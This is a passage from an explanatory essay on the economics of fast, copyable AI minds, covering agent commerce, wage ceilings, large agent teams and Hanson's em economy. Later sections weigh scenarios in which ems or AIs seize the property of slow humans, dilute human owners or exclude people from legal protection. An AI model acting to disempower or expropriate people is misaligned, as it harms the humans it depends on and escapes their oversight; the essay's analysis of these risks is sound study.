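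All three tests varied where an offer appeared on a list, not when it arrived. In the Microsoft experiment, a business's place in the search results had almost no effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they still strongly favored the first offer they received. A newer model that treats all positions on a list equally may therefore still fail to wait for slower sellers.

### What agents buy in practice

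Visa distinguishes two kinds of trade by AI agents. In one, an agent buys something, such as a flight, for a person. In the other, one program makes a tiny payment to another, often for data or computing power. The second kind is closer to an economy of AIs, but reports about "agentic commerce" often mix the two.

AI agents still rarely buy things for people, but their purchases are growing quickly. More than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy on Black Friday, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found 197 times as many orders by agents as in the previous year's peak season. Forter sells services to online shops preparing for agents, and its figures cover only its own network. If agents' share of orders grew by the same factor again, they would place about one order in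 31.

Most of the public evidence on payments between programs comes from x402, a system that lets software pay for something on the web without a checkout page. A program asks for data, receives a price, and pays in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The payments go on a public ledger, so researchers can count them.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted about 137 million x402 payments, worth $44 million, on the protocol's main network in the 280 days to June 2026. But 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, with money going from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64 percent were between wallets that appeared to be linked. Real trade between independent parties was worth between $0.19 million, the amount that demonstrably reached a named service, and $20.3 million, the amount the researchers couldn't show to be fictitious.

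The number of payments is easy to inflate because the companies that process them also cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 137 million payments for about $356,000 in fees. There also appear to be few active sellers, since a catalogue of more than 25,000 services led to only 811 separate recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Even real payments may come from simple scripts instead of AI agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three networks and removed suspicious ones, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, looked like the work of agents. Hodge estimates that agents currently spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The tests count only payers whose payments vary in size, so they miss an agent that repeatedly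 buys the same thing at the same price. Payment records would also omit agents that work for the same company and pass tasks to one another for free.

This market is small, but it illustrates why people stop approving each payment. Hodge's totals imply an average payment of about 26 cents. If a person who earns $30 an hour takes a minute to approve one, the approval costs 50 cents. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* makes the same point and adds that approval steps in digital wallets still hold up many such payments. People can still keep some control by approving a budget instead. One approval of a $50 monthly budget covers about 190 average payments.

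Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market with real goods in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with one another in a chat channel without asking anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods. AIs did all the negotiating, but the goods in every sale passed from one person to another.

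Leaving people out of the negotiation had drawbacks. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had, which it could have avoided by asking him a single question. In parallel trial runs, some people had a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair. The participants were volunteers from an AI company with little money at stake, but people watching more closely might not have noticed either, since they would have needed to see what a better agent could get.

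### Would fast minds drift apart?

Fast minds might also grow apart from people culturally. For most of history, a message took months to cross a continent. Distant groups invented words and customs faster than they could share them, so languages split into dialects and then into separate languages. The telegraph and the telephone helped reverse this. A message now reaches the other side of the world in about a quarter of a second, fast enough for conversation.

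For a mind that runs a million times faster than a person (k = 1,000,000), a quarter of a second feels like almost three days, and a person who takes five minutes to answer is silent for nearly ten years. At a k of a billion, a quarter of a second feels like eight years. Such minds would be out of touch with people and also with equally fast minds in other cities. On this argument, there would be a great many local AI civilizations rather than a single one, each with a long history that people would barely have time to notice.

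Sandberg sees a similar danger for large organizations. An empire can't hold a province that can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. If thinking speeds up everywhere but messages don't, distant parts of an organization have more reason to make their own decisions, and some may break away.

The speeds in this argument are far beyond those of current systems. A k of a million comes from the comparison of clock rates that Erdil disputed. At a k of 100, the quarter of a second is like 25 seconds to an AI, which is awkward for a conversation but not for an exchange of messages. This kind of drift would therefore affect AIs' contact with people, who take minutes or days to answer, long before it affected their contact with one another.

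Critics also reply that the argument assumes fast AIs would get impatient as people do. An AI whose goals involve the rest of the world can wait, or run more slowly for a while. How much it cares about next year may depend on how long it expects to exist and how far ahead it can plan, rather than on how fast it thinks. An AI that expects to live through a million subjective years might not mind waiting ten of them for an answer.

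Distant AIs could also send each other far more than distant people could. A settler's letter home contained a few pages of news, but an AI could send a full record of its work. Two groups with a k of 1,000 that exchanged their records once a day would hear from each other only every 2.7 years in their own time, but they would then learn everything that had happened. People couldn't keep up, because they would have only a day to read what the AIs had produced in those 2.7 years. They would have to rely on AIs to summarize it.

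A patient AI can also fall behind rivals that don't wait. If it pauses for a week to hear what people think, those rivals get a week's lead, and how much that matters depends on how fast the economy is growing. But AIs that lose touch with the slow world may fall behind too, since rivals that stay in touch can get more land, energy and materials. An AI that wants more chips still has to deal with the people who run the mines, power stations and factories, and wait for them.

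## What changes when a fast mind can be copied?

A fast AI doesn't have to wait for slow people if it can start another copy of itself to do their part. When readers revisited Hanson's essay on self-sufficiency in 2012, one argued that copying sets AI apart from earlier newcomers that worked much faster than their neighbours. Those newcomers had either sped up their neighbours or slowed down, but a fast AI would find it far easier to surround itself with copies than to speed people up. The reader added that an economy of copies could be as interdependent as Hanson expected, but that this wouldn't help people if they weren't part of it.

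Copying would matter even if AIs were no faster than people. Cold Takes' *The Duplicator* describes a hypothetical machine that instantly copies people, including their memories and skills. Much of today's economy goes into making the most of people with scarce abilities. A hospital may search for years for a second surgeon as good as its best one, whereas a company whose AI can do a job well can run a thousand copies of it as soon as it has the chips.

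Copying also weakens one of Hanson's reasons for expecting trade, that modern production needs more kinds of specialist than any small group can supply. In another online discussion, a commenter imagined a clan made up of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Each copy studies a different field for a few months of its own time, and the clan soon has world-class specialists in all of them. At a k of 1,000, three months of study take just over two hours of human time. The clan needs little from outsiders except starting capital.

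The clan would learn most easily what people have written down. Much of what a chip factory's staff know is not written down, and a copy could learn it only by working in the factory or asking them. Even a clan that knew everything would need the factory to make chips.

### A ceiling on wages

In the earlier example, the number of AIs was fixed. Each AI could make 1,000 designs or carry out 100 inspections in an hour, while a person could make 1 design or carry out 10 inspections. If anyone can start another copy of the AI for its running cost of R an hour, that copy can carry out ten inspections in six minutes for R/10. Nobody will then pay a person more than R/10 for an hour of the same work. If R is $2, the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

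Comparative advantage still holds, and the person gets the best possible terms of trade. An inspection costs a copy ten times as much as a design, so competition among copies pushes the price of an inspection up to 10 designs, the top of the range in which both sides can gain. The person earns 100 designs an hour instead of the 1 they could make alone. But each design now costs a fifth of a cent to make, so the 100 designs are worth 20 cents.

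In general, a person's hourly wage for a task cannot exceed R divided by the AI's lead, which is the AI's speed at the task divided by the person's. People will look for the task where that lead is smallest. The table includes the measured speed ratios for small web-page chores (0.27) and office work (8.5). Its figures assume that the AI's work is as good as a person's, though the office agents' work was not.

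| AI's lead at the task | Highest wage if R = $0.20 | If R = $2 | If R = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (the AI is slower) | $0.74 | $7.41 | $74 |
| 1 | $0.20 | $2 | $20 |
| 8.5 | $0.02 | $0.24 | $2.35 |
| 100 | $0.002 | $0.02 | $0.20 |

An AI can therefore hold down wages even at a task where it is slower than people, provided it is cheap enough.

Prices for current AI systems suggest that setting R at $2 is about right. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 AI agents worked for 28.7 hours and wrote about 2 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for the finished version of the model they used (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At that price the output cost $80,000, or about $2.79 per agent-hour. Input tokens and the agents' own computers would add to the bill,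 but the price includes the seller's profit, which R does not.

The ceiling depends on competition between sellers. If one company owned the only AI that could do inspections, it might charge $50 an hour for a copy that costs $2 to run, and the most a person could earn would rise to $5.

The ceiling also depends on copies fully replacing the person. Suppose 1 design in 100 has a dangerous fault, which costs $1,000 if nobody finds it, and the AI misses a tenth of these faults. A second copy would probably miss the same ones. The missed faults cost an average of $1 per design. If a person has different blind spots and catches 80 percent of what the AI missed, each human inspection saves an average of 80 cents, and ten inspections an hour save $8. But a differently trained AI might do just as well, and then the ceiling would apply again.

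Finally, the ceiling assumes that there are enough chips and energy to run another copy whenever one is useful. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but can do an office professional's work, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. While such chips are scarce, using one for inspections means giving up that income. The six minutes it needs for ten inspections then cost $2 or $20 instead of 20 cents, and a person's wage can rise to match. In Smith's example, the human doctor keeps the patient for the same reason.

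AI chip production has been doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours. If each doubling halved what an extra chip could earn, those earnings would take between six and seven years to fall from $200 an hour to the running cost of $2, and a little over three years to fall from $20. New uses for AI would prolong the shortage, while software that fits more copies on each chip would shorten it. The article describes a future with billions of AI workers for hire at tens of cents an hour, and at 30 cents the inspector's ceiling would be 3 cents.

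Wages could rise a good deal before that. 80,000 Hours expects a boom at first, because jobs that AI can't yet do, including many manual ones, become bottlenecks. Copying software won't hold down electricians' pay until robots can wire houses. The wage ceiling would therefore reach different jobs at different times, and workers it affected might still move to jobs it hadn't reached.

### Speed against numbers

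When a job can be split into independent parts, running several copies at once is a cheaper way to save time than speeding up one copy. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price per token. A job that takes ten hours and costs $1,000 in the ordinary mode would take at least four hours and cost $2,000 in the fast one. Ten ordinary copies, each doing a tenth of the job, would finish in an hour for the same $1,000.

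Most large jobs contain some steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a job takes a person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours form a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. The other 900 hours can be shared out. With N copies that each work k times as fast as a person, the job takes

(100 + 900/N) / k

hours.

| Team | Time for the job |
|---|---|
| 1 copy at human speed | 1,000 hours |
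| 10 copies at human speed | 190 hours |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 101 hours |
| 1 copy at 10 times human speed | 100 hours |
| 10 copies at 10 times human speed | 19 hours |

A single mind at ten times human speed beats any number of copies at human speed. Splitting the work among copies still helps when the minds are fast, as the last row shows, and an AI developer with enough chips can run many fast copies at once.

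The formula overstates how fast large teams are, because it leaves out the time members spend keeping track of one another. If every extra copy adds six minutes to the job while the others read its notes, a team of 95 copies is the fastest and takes about 119 hours. A thousand copies take about 201 hours, longer than ten would. If a shared database cuts the six minutes to 3.6 seconds, the fastest team has about 950 copies and finishes in 102 hours. The number of copies worth running therefore depends heavily on how they are organized.

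Organizations can avoid some of this delay by planning ahead. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as anyone protecting their own gum. The company doesn't need to do any new thinking at that moment, because it worked out its procedures and incentives months or years before. A huge team of AIs might similarly act very quickly on an existing plan but take much longer to agree on a new one.

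### Can research be done in parallel?

If more copies meant proportionally faster research, AIs could soon invent their way around the slow parts of the economy. Economists often assume a weaker relationship, in which the speed of research is proportional to

N^λ

where N is the number of researchers and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland's discount for headcount is heavier and implies a λ of about 0.28.

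In this formula, a large enough N can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told the research group Epoch AI in an interview that this can't be right. Trammell's example is an assembly line whose owner brings in engineers to speed it up. More engineers will improve it faster, but even an infinite number of them could achieve only so much in five minutes.

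Trammell attributes the limit to the slow connections between human brains. A big project is hard to divide among people who each have only a faint understanding of their own part in it. Language, writing and the internet all made this easier, and AI might make it much easier. Instead of hiring three more researchers, a laboratory could run a single mind four times as large, with no communication gap between its parts. A fixed λ could therefore underestimate AI research as well as overestimate it.

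Ordinary copies of one AI are somewhere between a group of people and one large mind. They start with the same knowledge and use words in the same way, which saves a lot of explaining. But as soon as they work on different things, each learns something the others don't know, and they have to share it through writing and reading, as people do.

The history of human science is a rough guide to what happens when the number of researchers grows. One commenter on Grace's post reported counting important advances on four lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so on those figures the additional scientists added almost nothing. The commenter thought the cause was limited attention, since scientists can read only so many papers and mostly read those that others already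 cite.

A commenter who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, disagreed. The early graphene experiments were fairly simple, but within a few years researchers had done the easy ones, so a publishable result required extremely delicate work. The commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

These two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. Copies that could read every paper would largely remove a shortage of attention. They would not bring back the easy discoveries, but they could make more of the hard ones at once.

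Economic estimates also show falling returns, though less extreme ones. Trammell cites a well-known 2020 paper which found that, over the last century, research effort had to grow three times as fast as productivity, so 2 percent annual productivity growth required 6 percent annual growth in research effort. This ratio may not measure how hard ideas are to find. More recent work by the economist James Bessen and a co-author suggests that a growing share of research goes into replacing rivals' products, which makes money for one company but adds little to total output. Copies employed by competing companies could waste effort in the same way.

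### What large teams of agents have done

In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages, and mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard had been working since 2024 on a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher finished a Lean version in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

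Adding agents was not enough. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together. As Martin explains, the team succeeded after it moved to a platform that kept a shared map of the proof. The map linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so an agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each piece had its own file, and agents didn't have to edit one another's work.

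Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without the platform or the researcher's direction. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. The team took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents, because the 1,000 agents had other advantages. They ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the earlier team had already proved, along with the necessary definitions and a list of 60 statements to prove. Even so, if the earlier team had about 50 agents, the later team used 20 times as many and was only nine times as fast.

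The agents also spent much of their time not writing. Each averaged about 19 tokens a second (two billion tokens over 28,700 agent-hours), less than a third of the previous model version's usual writing speed. They presumably spent the rest of the time reading, running Lean's checks and waiting. Computing resources were another limit. When Anthropic tried teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and staff had to stop or restart them. In the large run, every agent had its own virtual machine.

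Nobody had to explain anything to the agents while they worked, though automatic messages reminded the leader 19 times how much time was left. A person could hardly have followed them, since reading that much output as ordinary prose would take about 50 working years. Software also supervised the agents, with one program checking each command before it ran and another reviewing their actions. Yet the agents relied on Wiles's mathematics and on Lean's library of proofs, which people had built over years. This is a small case of the one-way integration described earlier.

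Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which had already been proved, the problem OpenAI's agents worked on had been open for about 90 years. The question was whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. They can, according to the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of work for a single agent.

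That doesn't mean one agent would have needed a century to find the proof, or that 1,000 agents couldn't have found it in a month. A single successful run can't show how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the model's ability. It's also unclear how much people contributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result controversial, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool.

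The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that adding more agents makes AI much more capable. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that more agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder problems, and that the gains may stop altogether. In the experiments he compares, the benefit of adding agents levels off far sooner than forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" assume. Naam also points out that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7 percent more experiments for each doubling of tokens.

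The OpenAI figures are weak evidence about agents in particular. AI experiments need chips, so a chip shortage would limit the number of experiments however many agents were writing code. The experiments may also be better chosen than before. Naam accepts that the data are thin and that the returns could improve. Smith, who republished the essay, was unsure how much the argument matters while individual models keep getting better.

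The two Fermat runs fit Naam's view, since the larger team was faster at something a smaller one had already done. The Navier–Stokes proof may count against that view, depending on how many agents it needed.

Better organization can help as much as adding more agents. The coding company Cursor had an old and a new version of its agent team build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The better-coordinated version produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost (Lin, 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). For the wage ceiling, this means that the cost of finished work can fall even if the price of chips doesn't.

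Mathematics and programming suit large teams unusually well, because a computer can check each piece as soon as someone submits it. Ten thousand agents designing a marketing campaign would have no such check, and someone would have to decide which of their ideas to use.

### Copies as assistants

Copies can help people get up to speed, though the reader who raised the copying argument thought trying to do that was almost futile. A company that can run a thousand copies to replace its staff can instead give each employee several. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and AI agents sharing a workspace, where the people set the strategy and the agents carry it out. 80,000 Hours calculates that once models can do a mid-level engineer's work, existing data centres could give each researcher at the leading AI companies the equivalent of about 100 assistants.

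AI assistants could greatly raise a person's output. Suppose a consultant needs five hours to write a report and finishes eight in a 40-hour week. If an AI writes the reports and the consultant spends half an hour explaining and checking each one, the total rises to 80. Two copies of the AI, each taking an hour per report, are enough to keep the consultant fully occupied. A hundred copies could write 4,000 reports a week, but the consultant would have only 36 seconds for each.

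Extra copies therefore help only if each report needs less of the consultant's time. For instance, some copies could check the reports first and pass on only the doubtful ones. Others could spend hours answering a client's questions, since a copy doesn't get bored with a slow listener. The consultant would still read at a human pace, but could spend that time on the decisions that matter most.

Handing over part of a job sometimes saves no time. Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, who had to explain something to Trammell by email and then discuss it in a call. An AI might have written the email better and faster, but Mishkin would then have had to study its wording before the call, which would have taken longer than writing the email herself. As long as the AI couldn't make the call, it was quicker for her to do both.

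Mishkin would lose both to an AI that could do them. Trammell infers that the economic effects of AI could come later, and then more suddenly, than a list of automated tasks would suggest. People with AI assistants might keep their whole jobs for longer than expected and then lose them all at once.

How long the arrangement lasts depends on whether people direct copies better than another copy would. An AI led the team in the second Fermat run, but a consultant who knows what a client really wants may keep directing copies for longer. That consultant gains when R falls, because assistants get cheaper. An assistant for an eight-hour day costs about $22 at $2.79 an hour, and $2.40 at 30 cents an hour.

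The inspector in the earlier example gets no such benefit. Someone whose wage is R/10 has to work ten hours to pay for one hour of an assistant, however low R falls, unless they have other income.

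## Could people prosper from a fast economy in which they no longer work?

People whose wages have collapsed could still live well if they owned part of the economy that replaced them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) gives the fullest account of such an economy. He assumes that engineers learn to make brain emulations, or ems, and can copy them cheaply, then uses standard economics, physics and computer science to predict the resulting society.

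Hanson expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI has already gone much further, while nobody has emulated a human brain, so the book is now more useful as a worked example than as a forecast. But much of its economics requires only that workers can be manufactured and run at different speeds.

### Fast workers in crowded cities

An em needs processors to think and memory to store its mind. If it runs twice as fast, it needs about twice as much processing power but no more memory. The cost of running it for an hour is therefore

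P × k + M

where k is its speed ratio, P is the cost of processing at human speed and M is the cost of memory. Hanson expects memory to be a negligible part of the cost at anything from a millionth of human speed upward. Up to about a million times human speed, an hour of an em's own thinking time then costs roughly the same however fast it runs, so an employer can choose the speed that suits the job. (Today's AI services, by contrast, charge extra for speed, as Anthropic does for its fast mode.)

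Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that the cost of memory limits how slowly it makes sense to run an em. Slowing an em reduces its processing cost but not its memory cost, so halving its speed halves the total cost only while processing makes up nearly all of it. Once processing and memory cost the same, halving the speed saves a quarter of the total, and halving it again saves only a sixth of what is left. Hanson's middle estimate is that the two costs are equal at a ten-billionth of human speed. An em that had run that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

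Very low speeds would suit retired ems, who could live on almost nothing. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast at work, partly because a fast manager can supervise more people. An em that operates a machine has to match the machine's pace. Hanson calls an em with a k of 1,000 a kilo-em, and a body that felt natural to it would be about a millimetre tall.

Hanson also expects speeds to cluster into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below. Ems in the same class could talk normally, but a meeting that lasts an hour for an em in one class would last about eight hours for an em in the class above. Faster ems would have higher status. The typical working em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human.

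Ems meet in virtual reality, so they don't have to travel, but signals between them still take time. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than people, can meet comfortably within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light makes the round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which feels like a tenth of a second to a kilo-em. For ems that run 10,000 times faster than people, the limit shrinks to 1.5 kilometres. Fast ems who work together therefore crowd into city centres, although Hanson thinks the very fastest would often be on the outskirts.

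Congestion limits the size of human cities. In a short 2015 paper, Hanson cites estimates that doubling a city's population raises output per person by 10 percent and traffic congestion costs per person by 34 percent. Ems would get the gains without most of the traffic, so nearly all of them might live in a few enormous cities, or even one. People would live outside these cities, where cooling pipes would fill about half the space and the hardware might be almost as hot as boiling water.

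### Low wages and monthly doubling

Copying keeps an em's wage close to its running cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once ems copied from 1,000 different people compete for jobs. Ems on such wages wouldn't go hungry or fall ill, but they would work most of the time. They would spend most of their pay on computers, energy and cooling, so that money would go to whoever owned those things.

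Cheap copying also removes a limit on growth. If a company today buys twice as many machines but can't find more workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Factories in an em economy could make workers as quickly as machines, so both could double together. The economy could then grow about as fast as its factories could reproduce themselves.

Hanson bases one estimate of that speed on 3D printers that can print half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. His other estimate extends the pattern of earlier jumps in economic growth and gives a doubling time of a week to a month. He assumes one month for the rest of the book. The world economy now takes roughly 15 years to double.

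Hanson doesn't think the speed of ems would contribute much to this growth. If cost is proportional to speed, an em running at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does about as much work. The growth comes mainly from making labour in factories, so an economy of slow but cheap copies could also leave people behind.

### Keeping up

People would lose their jobs soon after ems became cheap, but they would begin with all the land, shares, bonds and patents. Hanson hopes they would become something like today's retirees. Their share of the world's wealth would fall, but their total wealth would grow quickly. They would stay connected to the em economy through what they owned, though they would no longer work in it.

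After twelve monthly doublings, the economy is 4,096 times its original size. A portfolio that grows half as fast, doubling every two months, is only 64 times its original size, so its owner's share of the economy has fallen to 1/64 of what it was.

| Months | Size of the economy | Size of the portfolio | Owner's share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | about 1/3 |
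| 6 | 64 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 1/64 |
| 24 | about 16.8 million | 4,096 | 1/4,096 |

Whether this owner is rich depends on what they want to buy. If cars cost the same as before, the owner can afford 64 times as many. But if the price of a seaside house rises as fast as the economy, an owner who could just afford one at the start now has only a sixty-fourth of the price.

Very small savings would be enough to live on if ordinary prices held steady. At a return of 100 percent a month, $5,000 in shares pays $5,000 a month indefinitely. The slower portfolio earns 41 percent a month, so about $12,000 would provide the same income. Trammell makes a similar point about less extreme growth in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he says he thinks a little saving would support a lot of people. But if an owner spends the whole return, the portfolio never grows, so its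 share of the economy halves every month.

Someone who owns nothing gets none of the returns, and saving later is much less effective than saving early. A dollar invested after twelve doublings buys 1/4,096 of the share it would have bought at the beginning. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the change could happen within five years once it began. He recommended making sure in advance that everyone has enough assets or insurance.

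### Courts, elections and inheritance

Even people who own shares depend on institutions that work at human speed. Suppose someone steals shares worth $1 million and the owner takes a year to win them back in court. If the shares have grown with the economy, they are now worth about $4.1 billion. A court that awards the original $1 million plus 5 percent interest lets the thief keep almost all of that. The court could instead order the thief to return the shares themselves, if the thief still had them.

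Inheritance has the same problem. If an estate sits in cash for six months while officials check the will, the heirs receive a sixty-fourth of the share of the economy they would have had if it had stayed invested. People could hire fast ems to manage their money and argue their cases, but they would have little chance of checking the ems' work.

Elections might be too slow to matter. Hanson thinks the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, so it could begin and end between two elections. Ems could vote far more often, but giving each em one vote would work badly, since anyone rich enough could copy their supporters. Hanson considers it feasible to weight votes by speed, though this would need intrusive monitoring. In an electorate with equal numbers of people and kilo-ems, people would then have about 0.1 percent of the votes.

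### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, published ten criticisms and found monthly doubling the least believable claim (Caplan, 2016). He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to shortages of natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. People would also have to do any essential job that ems did badly, and they would work at their usual speed.

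In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Obstacles delayed those changes but didn't prevent them, and a city or nation that removed the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that doubling the economy every month would require people to overcome bottlenecks faster and faster. He put the odds of that at one in a million at best, even if ems existed.

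Hanson's assumption that ems can do every human job removes labour bottlenecks, but others would remain. An em economy would have to reproduce factories that make advanced chips as well as 3D printers, which are much easier to copy. That makes a doubling time of a month look optimistic, though it doesn't justify odds as long as Caplan's.

Slower growth would give courts and voters more time, but it would make it harder to live without working. An income of $5,000 a month requires savings of $1.2 million at a return of 5 percent a year, but only $5,000 at a return of 100 percent a month. An economy that replaced most workers without growing much faster would be bad for people with modest savings.

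Caplan also complained that only about 2 percent of the book, by his estimate, is about biological people, even though they become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would happen to religion and politics. Hanson replied that very little would happen to people in such a short time.

They also disagreed about whether rich people without jobs would be what Hanson called "marginalized". Caplan compared them to the majority shareholders of a car company, who are in charge even though they never assemble a car. Hanson accepted that people could own most of the em economy for a while and direct its spare resources. But in a comment under Caplan's first post, he wrote that shareholders have little control over public companies today and would have even less over a firm run by kilo-ems.

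### Would ems respect human property?

Caplan's most serious objection is that ems might seize the property of their rich, slow human neighbours. If each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, Caplan puts the chance of seizure at around 40 percent a year, because many generations of ems pass in one human year.

That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 25 years per generation, a kilo-em's year contains 40, which lowers the risk to 18 percent over one year and 33 percent over two. The risk is still alarming, but Caplan chose the 0.5 percent for illustration. He also treats each generation as a new chance of disaster, although some causes of conflict, such as a fall in dividends or a disputed court case, depend on events at human speed.

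Hanson has two reasons to expect that ems would not seize people's property. Ems may rely on the same courts, banks and governments as people do, and seizing one group's property would make everyone else's less secure. Like people, retired ems would also be slow, unproductive and dependent on their investments, so a working em that expected to retire would have a personal reason to protect such owners.

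Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog post, that someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they obeyed the law. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could have a long and prosperous retirement. Fast minds could agree to exclude people from that protection, so it would help to mix human and em institutions early, as he recommends.

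Hanson calls this a "reasonable hope" and admits that he can offer few guarantees. Caplan thought this left his calculation unanswered. Yet Caplan doubts that ems would be dangerous, because he expects people to copy only the most docile workers and treat them as slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson objects that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers aren't especially productive. If Hanson is right, people would share the world with independent-minded ems and would depend more on the law to protect their property.

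Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people could live off an AI economy by default, even if they owned all of it at the start. In a competitive economy, owners who contribute nothing are an expense, and firms may look for ways to avoid paying them. For example, without seizing anything, a firm could issue new shares to its own managers until the original owners held only a small part of it.

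### Who owns the machines?

Hanson treats people mostly as a group, but wealth is very unevenly divided among them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider what would happen if AI and robots could do all work. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 percent owned no shares, even through a fund.

Many others have most of their savings in a house, which Trammell and Patel think would be a poor investment in an automated economy. An ordinary house doesn't help make robots or electricity. Much of its value comes from being near other people and their jobs, and the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

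The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that full automation would freeze inequality at its current level, because nobody could get ahead by working or starting a company, and equally good AI advisers would earn everybody the same return on their investments. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow instead, because rich people save more of their income and can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

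Families would also find it harder to recover after losing their wealth. A young person who inherits nothing today can still save from wages. Without wages, children would depend on what their parents passed on, and if one generation spent it all, its descendants would stay poor unless somebody gave them money.

Rapid growth would make it cheap to help people who no longer work. After output had doubled twelve times, a tax of 1 percent of output would raise about 41 times as much as the whole economy produced at the start. The difficulty would be collecting it, because governments now raise most of their money by taxing labour. The economist Anton Korinek expects governments to tax consumption instead as wages fall, and eventually to tax AI capital.

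Capital can move abroad, and faster growth makes this easier. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade at a 5 percent annual return, after less than a year at 100 percent, and after less than three weeks if capital doubles monthly. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need international agreement, which they admit will be hard to get.

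Governments could hand out the proceeds as money or as shares. In the interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, worries that people who live on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever was in power. Shares would belong to them. But somebody has to choose the shares, and today's leading AI company could fail while an unknown robotics firm took over its market. A fund that held a little of everything would avoid that problem, though it would miss any part of the economy that stayed in private hands.

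People may get little warning that they need income from sources other than work. In a simulation by Korinek and a co-author, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, and then plunge. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the model, but if the pattern is right, wages would be high just before the fall, so people could save then but might see little reason to.

### Work that people want a person to do

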